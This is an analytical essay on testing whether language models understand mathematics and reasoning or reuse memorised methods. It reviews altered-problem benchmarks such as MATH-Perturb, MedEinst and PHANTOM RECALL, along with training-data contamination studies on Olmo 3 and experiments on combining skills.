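Huang and colleagues designed their benchmark to test a change of numbers separately from a change of method. They chose 279 problems from the hardest of MATH's five levels, and twelve PhD students wrote two altered versions of each. The original method still solves the simple version, which usually differs only in its numbers. In the hard version, a small edit makes that method fail. For example, a polynomial of higher degree may no longer factorise, or a larger number may make brute-force counting impractical. Every altered problem has a different answer from the original, so a model gets no credit for recalling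 the old one.

Eighteen models tried all three versions without a calculator or any other tool. These are the results for eight of them, with accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version | Fall from simple to hard | Hard-version errors that match the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 16.5 | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 12.9 | 10 of 61 |
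| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2 | 82.8 | 67.0 | 15.8 | 13 of 92 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 15.4 | 5 of 77 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 22.6 | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 19.7 | 13 of 171 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 10 of 203 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 55.2 | 34.4 | 20.8 | 17 of 183 |

The best models did about as well on the simple version as on the originals, so their scores did not depend on having seen particular numbers. By contrast, MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model not in the table, solved 32% of the originals from MATH's public training set but only 5% of those from the test set. On simple versions of the training problems, its score dropped to 7%. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that had memorised individual problems.

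Every model scored lower on the hard version than on the original problems. Huang and colleagues intended the hard problems to require more advanced skills as well as a new method, so part of the drop reflects difficulty. To find out how much, they read wrong answers to hard problems where the model had solved at least one of the easier versions. Some errors were ordinary, such as algebra slips or missing cases. In others, the model ignored the change to the problem or applied the old technique without checking that it still worked. From 20 errors, Huang and colleagues estimate that the second kind made up 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

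The 40% comes from a sample of only 20, so the true share could easily be 22% or 61%. On 56 problems, o1-mini solved an easier version but missed the hard one. If 40% of these errors came from reusing a familiar method, they would account for about 22 problems, or roughly half of the 46-problem gap between its scores on the simple and hard versions. The hard versions' greater difficulty would explain the rest.

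Some of the errors that Huang and colleagues attribute to memorisation may also come from misreading the question. One original problem asks for all the whole numbers that satisfy an equation. The hard version changes the equation and asks for only the smallest solution, which is 10. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but gave both solutions, 10 and 13, as the original problem required.

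The table also includes models with nearly equal scores on the originals, and comparing these is closer to the comparisons made in education. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved 164 of the 279 originals, and the general-purpose GPT-4 Turbo solved 159. On the hard version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 76 and GPT-4 Turbo solved 96. This fits the idea that a routine expert falls behind once the familiar method stops working. But the 95% interval for the difference on the hard version is about 0 to 15 percentage points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, and I would not conclude much from one pair picked out of eighteen models.

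Huang and colleagues also showed models the original problem and its solution before asking the altered question. This helped nearly every model on the simple version. On the hard version, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had previously missed but missed 24 it had previously solved. The researchers attribute the losses to misleading examples, though some are probably chance, since o1-mini's answers to the same question vary between attempts. The original was still a useful example on balance, since nearly every model in a follow-up comparison did better with it than with a random problem from the same subject.

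### Fixation and the water jars

In the 1940s, the psychologist Abraham Luchins studied how people keep using a familiar method when a simpler one is available. He asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, a person can get 100 units by filling the largest jar, pouring off 21 and then pouring off 3 twice. After several problems that could all be solved this way, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The same method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but 23 − 3 is much quicker. Most people who had practised the longer method kept using it, while people who came to the problem fresh usually found the shorter one. Psychologists call this fixation, mental set or the *Einstellung* effect.

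Luchins also used a problem on which the recipe fails. The task is to measure 25 units with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units. Subtracting 3 from 28 solves it, but the recipe gives 42. Some practised people could not solve it at all. The people without practice matter because they show that the problem is easy for someone who has not acquired the habit. Tests of altered benchmark items usually lack this group, because a researcher can't easily produce the same model without its training on the original problem.

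Researchers can more easily control a habit that forms within a single conversation. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) gave three models sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, which need several steps, and 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the sevens cancel. Seeing the longer problems first did not lengthen the models' solutions to the short ones. When told to reason step by step, the models took three steps whether or not they had seen the longer problems first. Haq and colleagues conclude that the models show mental set, but the earlier problems can't have caused a habit that was the same without them. The study used only six problems of each kind, so it could also have missed a real effect.

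*MemTrapBench* (2026) uses a longer build-up, with 30 to 40 conversational turns that favour a complicated strategy before a problem with a much simpler solution. Models score low for using the complicated strategy, even where it would work. This scoring measures inefficiency, as Luchins's problem with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units does. Such problems provide weaker evidence about understanding than problems on which the old strategy gives a wrong answer.

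### Familiar puzzles and familiar diagnoses

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) looked for fixation that models acquire in training. They collected 25 logic puzzles, most of them well known, and wrote 149 altered versions by changing constraints, numbers or other details so that each had a new answer. The eleven models had close to perfect scores on the originals, but the best model on the altered puzzles, OpenAI's o3, scored 59.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Five smaller models with public weights ranged from 22% to 50%.

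These numbers are hard to interpret because the puzzles were altered in different ways. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say in one place that the alterations keep the reasoning the same, and in another that they make the puzzle as trivial as possible. Some altered puzzles also contain a new trick. In one, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and without getting any fur wet. The river is frozen in the familiar riddle, but the altered version takes place on a hot, rainy day. A multiple-choice form of the puzzle gives the other possible answer, that the dog is bald. Someone who had never heard the original could easily miss that answer.

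The researchers say that stock solutions and over-elaborate reasoning account for most of the errors. But their detailed breakdown sorts reasoning steps into logical categories, such as insufficient evidence or an unsupported assumption. It does not count how many final answers would have been right for the original puzzle, which would test their claim more directly.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does count such answers. Its benchmark has 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case and a trap case. The trap case keeps most of the control's description but replaces the details that distinguish the disease from its closest rival, so that the rival becomes the correct diagnosis. The main measure, the bias trap rate, is how often a model that diagnosed the control case correctly gives the same diagnosis for the trap case.

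GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the control cases correctly. In the matching trap cases, it gave the original diagnosis 51.9% of the time and the correct new diagnosis 29.1%. The remaining 19.1% were other mistakes, which are left out of the bias trap rate. The bias trap rate was 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ranged from 37% to 66% across the 17 models and model-based systems.

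This is better evidence of fixation than a fall in accuracy, because the wrong answers cluster on one predictable diagnosis. But a careful reader who made a mistake would also be most likely to choose that diagnosis, since most of the description still fits it. Chen and colleagues chose cases where the two diseases were almost equally likely. A model that always picked pneumonia over a particular rival disease, whatever the details, would get the pneumonia control cases right and give the predicted wrong answer in every trap case. It would look fixated even though its answers never depended on the evidence in either kind of case.

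Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1% of them. That is reassuring about the quality of the cases, but agreeing that a diagnosis is appropriate is easier than reaching it unaided. I would like to know how often doctors who see only the trap case give the original diagnosis. If they do so a third of the time, much of GPT-5's 51.9% reflects the difficulty of the cases.

### Other reasons for a lower score

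Altering a problem can make it harder even if the same methods still solve it. *RIDE* (2025) rewrites competition problems to make them harder, using item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The models' scores fell by an average of 21.7% of their original value, and GPT-5's score also fell. The added difficulty can explain these drops without assuming that the models rely on templates.

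The best way to rule out difficulty as the cause of errors on altered problems is to make them easier than the originals. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested both people and models on 30 pairs of this kind. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday, so difficulty can't explain why a solver would still bring up the horse.

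A model may also treat the edit as a typo. Benchmark questions and web pages contain many mistakes, and an assistant often has to guess what a user meant. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tests this explanation on elementary-school problems with slightly altered conditions, by telling models that the question contains no errors and to answer it exactly as written. The instruction helped somewhat, which suggests that models had treated some of the edits as mistakes. But it did not eliminate the failures on the altered versions, and it generally lowered scores on the originals.

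People also miss such edits. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. Their answer shows that they did not read the question closely, but it is little evidence of whether they know the story. An altered problem tests understanding only if the solver has noticed the change, so it helps to ask the solver to restate the problem first.

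### Impossible twins of solvable problems

In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It* (October 2026), Yang and Wang distinguish noticing a change in a problem from acting on it. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair is solvable, and the other has a changed value or assumption that makes the situation physically impossible, such as a load on a beam that would already have collapsed. Two independent numerical methods had to agree on every answer to within one part in a million. The models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the questions did not warn them about flaws.

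The solvable twin acts as a control, since a model that can't solve it has not shown that it has the method. Without it, a model that refused every problem would appear to have good judgement. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the flawed problems but also 14 of the sound ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol each rejected all 30 flawed problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 7 and Claude Sonnet 5 only 3. Skill at ordinary problems did not fully explain these differences. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the flawed problems, four times as many as Opus 4.8, even though it solved slightly fewer of a separate set of 25 solvable problems (16, compared with 19 for Opus 4.8).

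Yang and Wang then looked at what models wrote when they failed to reject a flawed problem. Three recent Claude models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to do so in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, and 11 then answered a corrected version of the problem and marked it "solved". In one problem, a gauge shows the end of a beam moving down by 2.84 mm, although the beam's other data imply that it lifts by 3.49 mm. Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, set the gauge reading aside and solved the rest. A scoring program that checked only whether a reply was marked "solved" would have recorded the same failure for a model that had noticed nothing. Sonnet 5, by contrast, ran a check that should have exposed the flaw on 14 of the 30 flawed problems but drew the wrong conclusion from the result.

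The evidence about what these models detected is fairly good but narrow. AI raters classified the replies, with numerical checks on the answers, but no human expert confirmed the classifications. Eight of the 12 failures came from one family of problems about beams that can lift off their support, where ignoring the gauge is a natural way to repair the problem.

The rejection scores were less stable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in its first three runs, then 12 in a run about a day later with the same prompts. Yang and Wang can't tell whether the model behind the service had changed or its answers just vary that much. When they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect, Opus 5's rejections rose from 12 to 30 and Opus 4.8's from 9 to 30. Some models also did worse on sound problems with the new format. Opus 4.8, for example, solved 19 of the solvable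 twins instead of 24. Two evaluators using different formats could have reached opposite conclusions about whether Opus 4.8 checks a problem's premises.

### Answers that fit the original problem

An evaluator can't tell from a lower score alone why the alteration mattered, but the wrong answers can help explain it. If the altered problems are simply harder, the errors should vary widely, as algebra slips do, whereas a model that is answering the old problem should often give the same wrong value, which the evaluator can work out beforehand.

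MATH-Perturb provides modest direct evidence of this. Across all 18 models combined, 6.5% of the wrong answers on the hard version matched the original problem's answer, compared with 4.5% on the simple version. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because many competition answers are small whole numbers. For the four models that scored highest on the original problems, the figures were 12.8% and 5.8%. Stronger models make fewer ordinary mistakes, so old answers can account for a larger share of their errors. Huang and colleagues also compared the full replies and found almost no word-for-word repetition, so the models were not reciting stored solutions.

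Counting how often a model repeats the original answer misses many cases in which it reuses the old method. In the earlier problem about pairs of numbers from 1 to 20, a model that still applies the template after the 3 is changed to 4 gets 85, which is wrong but doesn't match the original answer of 99. Test writers should therefore calculate the answer the old method gives on each altered problem, and choose edits for which that answer differs from both the correct one and those that likely slips would produce.

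Even an answer of 85 doesn't prove that the model has only a template, because it may have misread the question or taken the 4 for a misprint. To exclude these possibilities, a tester can state that the change is deliberate and check that the model repeats the condition correctly. If it does and still answers 85, the best explanation is that it used the subtraction without knowing why it worked.

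### When the gap is zero

If a model does equally well on the original items and on versions where the old method fails, that counts against blind use of a template. But the model may have applied another familiar template to the altered versions. Ordered selections are a standard topic in probability, and a model that answers 1/36 to the altered table problem may have been trained on hundreds like it.

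The altered items can also become familiar. Huang and colleagues released MATH-Perturb in early 2025, and the training data for later models could include its problems or close copies. They later added DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from early 2025, to their leaderboard. A high score from a model released in late 2026 would be harder to interpret than one from a model that finished training before the benchmark appeared.

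Tools can also close the gap in scores between original and altered problems. Huang and colleagues banned them because a short program that tries every possibility easily solves many of the problems. A model allowed to run code could solve both versions this way without adapting.

A zero gap may also just mean that the test was too easy or too small. A test can't distinguish between models that answer everything correctly, such as the three that rejected all of Yang and Wang's flawed problems. With 30 pairs, a model that fails on 5% of altered problems still has about a 21% chance of solving all 30.

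## Searches of training data for familiar items

A teacher who wants to know whether a test problem is new to a class can check the textbook, worksheets and lesson plans, which cover most of the mathematics the pupils have practised. Someone testing a language model rarely has comparable records. Most developers keep their training data secret, so when a model solves an altered item, outsiders can't check whether it was trained on something similar.

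Developers now usually train a model in three stages: pre-training on a huge, general collection of text, mid-training on a smaller, better one, and post-training on example conversations and problems. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) names only two model families whose data are public for all three stages, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, both from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation. With these models, anyone can search the training data for a test item instead of guessing from the model's answers whether it was there.

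### A search of the Olmo 3 data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the Olmo 3 data for semantic duplicates of items from four benchmarks. MBPP contains short Python tasks for beginners, and CodeForces contains problems from programming contests. MuSR is a set of long reasoning stories, from which they used the murder mysteries. ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out who has which house, pet or drink.

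A search for matching words would miss most semantic duplicates, so the researchers compared embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each test item, the researchers retrieved the training texts with the most similar embeddings. They searched all the post-training data but only a 1% sample of the much larger pre-training and mid-training collections.

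Two problems can have similar embeddings without being equivalent. Between 15% and 40% of the closest pairs, those with a similarity above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, were not duplicates. The researchers therefore had another model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, judge the candidate pairs. A pair counted as a duplicate if the two tasks were the same, or if the training task was more general and solving it would also solve the test item.

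The researchers found semantic duplicates for every MBPP test item and for 76% of the CodeForces problems, though the true CodeForces share may be higher because they searched so little of the pre-training data. They found none for MuSR and few for ZebraLogic, although Olmo 3's post-training data contained exact copies of about half the ZebraLogic puzzles. Those copies don't explain most of the model's progress on the puzzles, because its score rose from 18% to 28.4% during a stage in which the researchers found no copies, and then to 32.9% in the stage that included them.

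Gemini's judgments seem fairly reliable. On a small set of pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, it never marked an unrelated CodeForces pair as a duplicate, but it wrongly marked 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. That error rate could inflate the MBPP figure, because one false match among many candidates is enough to count a task as duplicated. The effect is probably small, since the single closest training text was already a duplicate for 90% of the MBPP tasks. For CodeForces, the closest text was a duplicate for 28% of tasks, and most duplicates were further down the list.

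### Same algorithm, different problem

Spiesberger and colleagues also sorted 2,350 duplicate pairs by form. Among the CodeForces pairs, 15% were nearly word-for-word restatements, 10% were paraphrases and 8% were more general versions of the test problem. In 63%, the two problems were different and shared only the algorithm, compared with 43% of the MBPP pairs. Even a problem with no published answer could have a duplicate in this sense.

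One MBPP task is to find the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a string such as 110001001. The matching training item is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as 1 and each 1 counts as −1, the string becomes −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, and the best run adds up to 4. A model that had learned the training item would still have to find this conversion, which is a small step for an experienced programmer but may be most of the problem for a beginner.

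The instructions for judging CodeForces pairs were also broader than the word "duplicate" suggests. A training problem counted as a duplicate if it supplied a significant insight needed for a major part of the test problem, even if it did not supply everything.

A duplicate also doesn't always come with a correct solution. In one of the published examples, the training text restates a contest problem in which Alice wants to eat as many cakes as possible and Bob wants to stop her, but the program that follows has Bob choose whichever option lets Alice eat more. In another, the duplicate of an MBPP task is a line of C for the volume of a sphere. It gives the wrong answer because C rounds 4/3 down to 1, though the same formula works in Python. The share of contest problems that Olmo 3 could have solved just by repeating a solution it had seen must therefore be lower than 76%, which is the share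 for which the data held a closely related problem.

### What the filters remove

Olmo 3's developers had tried to remove test items from their data. Like most developers, they looked for n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words or word fragments) that a training text shares with a benchmark. Such a filter can catch copies but, as Spiesberger and colleagues point out, it misses duplicates that are worded differently. Spiesberger and colleagues also looked at what nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, disclosed about their filtering. Every method the developers named compares strings of text. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions comparing meanings, and it does not explain how.

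*K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a group of open-source models, acknowledges this limit. The developers checked their training data against 208 benchmarks and removed documents that shared an 8-gram with a benchmark. Matches made up at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data. The developers conclude that contamination is rare, but note that the method will not find paraphrased or translated items. The match rate therefore measures accidental copying and gives little indication of how many test items would be familiar to the model.

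### Training on half a benchmark

Finding a duplicate in the training data doesn't show that it helped the model. To test this, Spiesberger and colleagues further trained a version of Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of half the items in a benchmark. They then tested it on that "seen" half, the other "unseen" half, and a control benchmark from a field they considered similar. A model that only memorises should improve on the seen half alone. One that learns how to solve that type of problem should improve on both halves, and one that gains a broader skill should also improve on the control. The researchers call a gain on both halves but not the control "shallow generalization".

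These are some of their results, with accuracy in per cent. They report one starting score for each benchmark, shown here under the unseen half.

| Benchmark | Training items | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Same plots, new stories | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
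| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points both on mysteries whose duplicates it had seen and on the others. It had evidently learned how to solve this kind of mystery, and this skill closely resembles routine expertise because every story follows the same plan. One of two suspects is guilty and the clues concern means, motive and opportunity, so a method that works on one story works on the rest.

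The model trained on solutions written by a stronger model, and the quality of those explanations also mattered. It scored about 86% to 87% when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the solutions and about 81% to 83% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini did. Those two models scored 91.6% and 84.0% themselves. The correct answers to the mysteries were the same in both cases, so the difference suggests that the model was learning from the reasoning.

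The ZebraLogic results are much less clear. Training on exact copies raised accuracy somewhat on both halves, but paraphrases had almost no effect, and one combination of rewording, reordering and new categories lowered accuracy to 28%. Olmo 3 had already trained on copies of about half the puzzles, so many of the "unseen" ones were not new to it.

On MBPP, exact copies raised scores on the seen half by 16.6 points and on the unseen half by only 2.4, as one would expect from memorisation. Semantic duplicates helped both halves by similar amounts, and they also raised HumanEval, the control for programming, by 11.7 points. Treating the two HumanEval scores as independent gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 22 points for that gain. The MBPP duplicates were new solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 with a comment above each line explaining it, so they may have been good teaching material.

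Training on similar texts that were not duplicates produced no clear gain on any of the benchmarks, and the ZebraLogic score fell by 14 points, so not all extra training on the same topic helps. But the training texts most similar to a MuSR mystery were not MuSR mysteries, so the comparison does not separate the effect of duplicates from that of practice on the benchmark's own type of problem. A stricter test would train the model on new mysteries that duplicate no test items, with solutions by the same teacher. The equal gains on the two halves suggest that new mysteries would work about as well as duplicates.

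### Duplicates at a natural rate

In those experiments the model trained almost entirely on duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran another test with a more realistic mixture. They had found that among the 0.1% of training texts most similar to an MBPP task, about 40% were duplicates of it, or about 4 in every 10,000 training texts. To match this rate for MuSR, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. A clean version kept all the ordinary examples, and another used exact copies of the mysteries instead of the duplicates.

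The table gives accuracy in per cent on the unseen mysteries after ten passes through the data. Guessing between the two suspects would give 50%.

| Model | Before training | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training with semantic duplicates gave an advantage of 10 to 11 points over training on clean data. The result is strongest for Alibaba's two Qwen models. Olmo showed no advantage after five passes, and about half of its final gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

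A model can memorise and learn at the same time. After training on exact copies of some mysteries, Qwen3.5-9B solved all of them, and it also did as well on unseen mysteries as the model trained on semantic duplicates.

Calling the rate "natural" is generous, because it comes from elementary Python tasks, which people write often, whereas the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data. They also duplicated 125 mysteries at once, so one training example in twenty was a murder mystery. The experiment shows what would happen if a benchmark's type of problem were that common in post-training, which is plausible for simple programming but less so for detective stories.

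### The control benchmarks

The claim that these gains are shallow depends on the flat control scores, which are weak evidence. The control for MuSR was True Detective, a harder set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored near chance. Scores that low can fail to show real differences, as with Burgess's eagle task. A model might get better at weighing clues and still not solve any more True Detective puzzles. Qwen3-8B did improve modestly on True Detective after training on the duplicates.

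The control for ZebraLogic was the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Olmo 3 got half of them right, so it had room to improve, but there is little reason to expect practice at logic puzzles to help with science. A flat ARC score would be unsurprising even if the model had become better at other kinds of logic puzzle.

HumanEval was the only one of the three controls that tested the same skill as its target benchmark and on which the model scored well above chance. It was also the only one on which the model's score rose. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their controls were imperfect, and recommend that developers report a control that comes from the same field as the benchmark and on which the model does well. For MuSR, one candidate would be the benchmark's own team allocation stories, in which the solver assigns three people to two jobs.

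### Contamination or education

If a model learns a general method from a training problem and uses it to solve an equivalent test problem, does that count as contamination or legitimate learning?

Training on similar problems can be called education because people learn this way. A pupil who practises finding the largest run in a list and then recognises the same problem in a string of 0s and 1s has not cheated. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) take this view in *BeyondBench*, a benchmark that generates new problems for every test. They try to prevent a model from having seen the exact problem, but regard learning a general strategy from similar problems as "genuine algorithmic learning". *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes filtering training data on the same principle. The developers removed only 27 of 12,999 prompts, because they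 kept those that shared just a general type of task with a test item.

The argument for calling overlap between training data and benchmarks contamination is that it makes scores misleading. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) compares benchmarks to schooling organised around exams. It argues that deleting the original questions is not enough, since paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic data can still point a model to the right answer. On this view, if a model has already studied most of the difficult algorithms, its high CodeForces score misleads anyone who takes it as evidence that the model can work them out for itself.

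In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 treats generalization as a matter of how far a model can go beyond what it has seen, rather than as a yes-or-no question. This view fits the range of duplicates in the Olmo data better than a yes or no would, but evaluators still have to decide how far a model must go.

A more useful question is whether training covers the benchmark more densely than it covers the tasks people bring to the model. Programmers often need to pick the even numbers out of a list, so an MBPP score may predict everyday performance well despite the duplicates. Hardly anyone needs to solve a mystery built to MuSR's plan. Including five hundred of them in the training data could raise the MuSR score by 10 points, but users would learn almost nothing from the increase about the model's other reasoning. Neither score shows that the model combined methods in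 a new way, because the duplicate may already have contained the combination.

### Long written answers

Memorising a multiple-choice answer takes one letter, but a worked solution may be hundreds of words long. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 added copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems and solutions. Up to ten copies made little difference, but at around a hundred the scores rose sharply towards the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero, which shows that the models had memorised solutions without learning even a template.

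That differs greatly from the MuSR result, and model size may explain why. The largest model that Schaeffer and colleagues trained had 344 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and models that small could solve almost no MATH problems without copies in their training data. The models that learned from MuSR duplicates had at least 7 billion parameters and far more skill to build on. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against applying their thresholds to much larger models.

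Longer solutions are harder to recall exactly because each additional word is another chance for an error. If a model reproduced each word correctly 99% of the time, it would reproduce a 100-word solution without error 37% of the time and a 400-word solution only 2% of the time. Training on enough copies of a solution removed this problem, because the model became more certain as the solution went on. But this held only at low temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words, and at 0 the model always chooses the most likely next word. Scores stayed stable up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on short solutions and by almost 100% on those around 400 tokens (word fragments) long.

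The researchers suggest that a high temperature can therefore expose memorised answers. This test has two weaknesses when applied to stronger models. Randomness also disrupts reasoning that doesn't rely on memorised answers, and the researchers' uncontaminated models solved too few problems to show by how much. The test would also miss a model that had learned a method from semantic duplicates, since using a method doesn't require reproducing an exact string of words.

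Contamination can also make useful training look harmful. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained the models further on MATH's separate practice problems, those that had seen few copies of the test became better at predicting its solutions. Models that had seen more than ten copies became worse, because they were forgetting the answers even as they learned some mathematics.

### Probing a model without its data

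For closed models, evaluators have to look for signs of familiarity in their behaviour. One method is to hide part of a test item and ask the model to fill it in. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* tried this with 513 MMLU questions on six models. In one version, the model was given the question and the correct answer and had to supply the wording of a missing wrong option. In the other, it had to supply a word removed from the question. On average, 72.5% of the questions produced signs of familiarity in at least one version.

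That figure is much too high to take at face value. The study assumes that a model with no memory of a question would almost never guess the missing word, but a model can often infer it from the rest of the sentence. Wrong options can be predictable too. MMLU's moral scenarios, for example, always offer the same four combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong". The strangest result is that DeepSeek-R1 partly reconstructed 76.6% of the missing options but never got an option or a word exactly right. The study attributes this to a special form of memory. A likelier explanation is that the scoring program compared the model's whole reply, including its reasoning, with a short expected answer. Running the same probe on newly written questions would show how often models can guess correctly.

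Other methods use the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, which tend to be higher for text it was trained on. These probabilities are unavailable for many closed models, and the methods are weak even with them. Shi and colleagues tested 18 such methods on OLMo 2, whose training data is known. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the best methods identified the training text 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

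In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three methods that pool these weak signals over a whole benchmark to make them more reliable. The methods were right in only 201 of 335 cases. One wrongly indicated that OLMo 2 had trained on the practice questions of MMLU. That method compares practice questions with test questions, so any difference between the two sets can look like a sign of training. The researchers conclude that statistical tests can't yet replace open records of a model's training data.

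A negative result is even harder to interpret. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derive roughly how many items an audit needs for an 80% chance of detecting contamination, if it may raise a false alarm 5% of the time:

items needed ≈ (2.49 / (share of items seen × separation))²

Separation is the average difference between the detector's scores for seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. If the model has seen a tenth of the items and the separation is 0.5, the audit needs about 2,500 items, but MBPP's test set has only 257. The formula behind this estimate is only a guide, and Shihab and colleagues found it unreliable for small samples. When they added test items to a model's training data, paraphrases left a weaker trace than exact copies. An audit that finds nothing is therefore least informative about semantic duplicates such as paraphrases,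 the kind that developers' filters miss.

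## Training experiments on combining known skills

Evaluators who can't search a model's training data can do some of the training themselves. They teach a model a set of skills, leave certain combinations of those skills out of this training, and then test the model on the combinations they left out. This is the closest that research on language models comes to assigning pupils to lessons at random. It is better in one respect, because researchers can train exact copies of the same model differently, whereas Schwartz and Martin had six classes of different pupils.

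### Held-out combinations

A held-out combination is one that a model has never practised as a whole, although it has practised every part. For example, suppose a model has practised two operations on strings of letters many times, but never one after the other. One puts a hyphen between neighbouring letters, so kqz becomes k-q-z. The other moves the first character to the end, so kqz becomes qzk. In the test, the model has to put hyphens in kqz and then move the first character. The right answer is -q-zk, while the opposite order gives q-z-k. The model therefore has to apply the operations in the right order and apply the second to the result of the first, not to the original string.

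Researchers usually give such operations meaningless names like func_16 and teach the model what each name stands for. No web page explains what func_16 does, so the researchers know how much practice the model has had with it.

### What the separate scores predict

If a model gets one step right at rate p and another at rate q, and its errors on the two are independent, it should get both right at rate pq. With rates of 0.9 and 0.8, that is 0.72. A score near 0.72 on the combined task suggests that joining the steps adds no difficulty, while a score of 0.30 suggests that the model's usual errors on each step don't account for all its failures.

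Errors are often not independent. Long strings may be hard for both operations, so the errors overlap and the model could score as high as 0.80. If the errors never fall on the same strings, the model fails 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 of the time and scores 0.70. The score stays between 0.70 and 0.80 for any amount of overlap, as long as each step is as reliable in the combination as it is alone and a wrong first step always makes the final answer wrong. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds error rates in the same way to put an upper limit on how often an answer assembled from a model's partial answers can be wrong.

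In practice, a step may well be less reliable inside a combination, because it receives unusual inputs. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, prove a limit that takes this into account:

chance of failing the combined task ≤ coverage factor × error rate on single steps

The coverage factor is the largest ratio, across all kinds of step and input, of how often a kind comes up in the combined task to how often it comes up in single-step practice. Suppose only 1% of practice items require the model to move the first character of a hyphenated string, but the combined task always does. The ratio is 1/0.01, or 100. A model with a 1% error rate in practice might make all its errors on those items, and it would then fail every combined problem.

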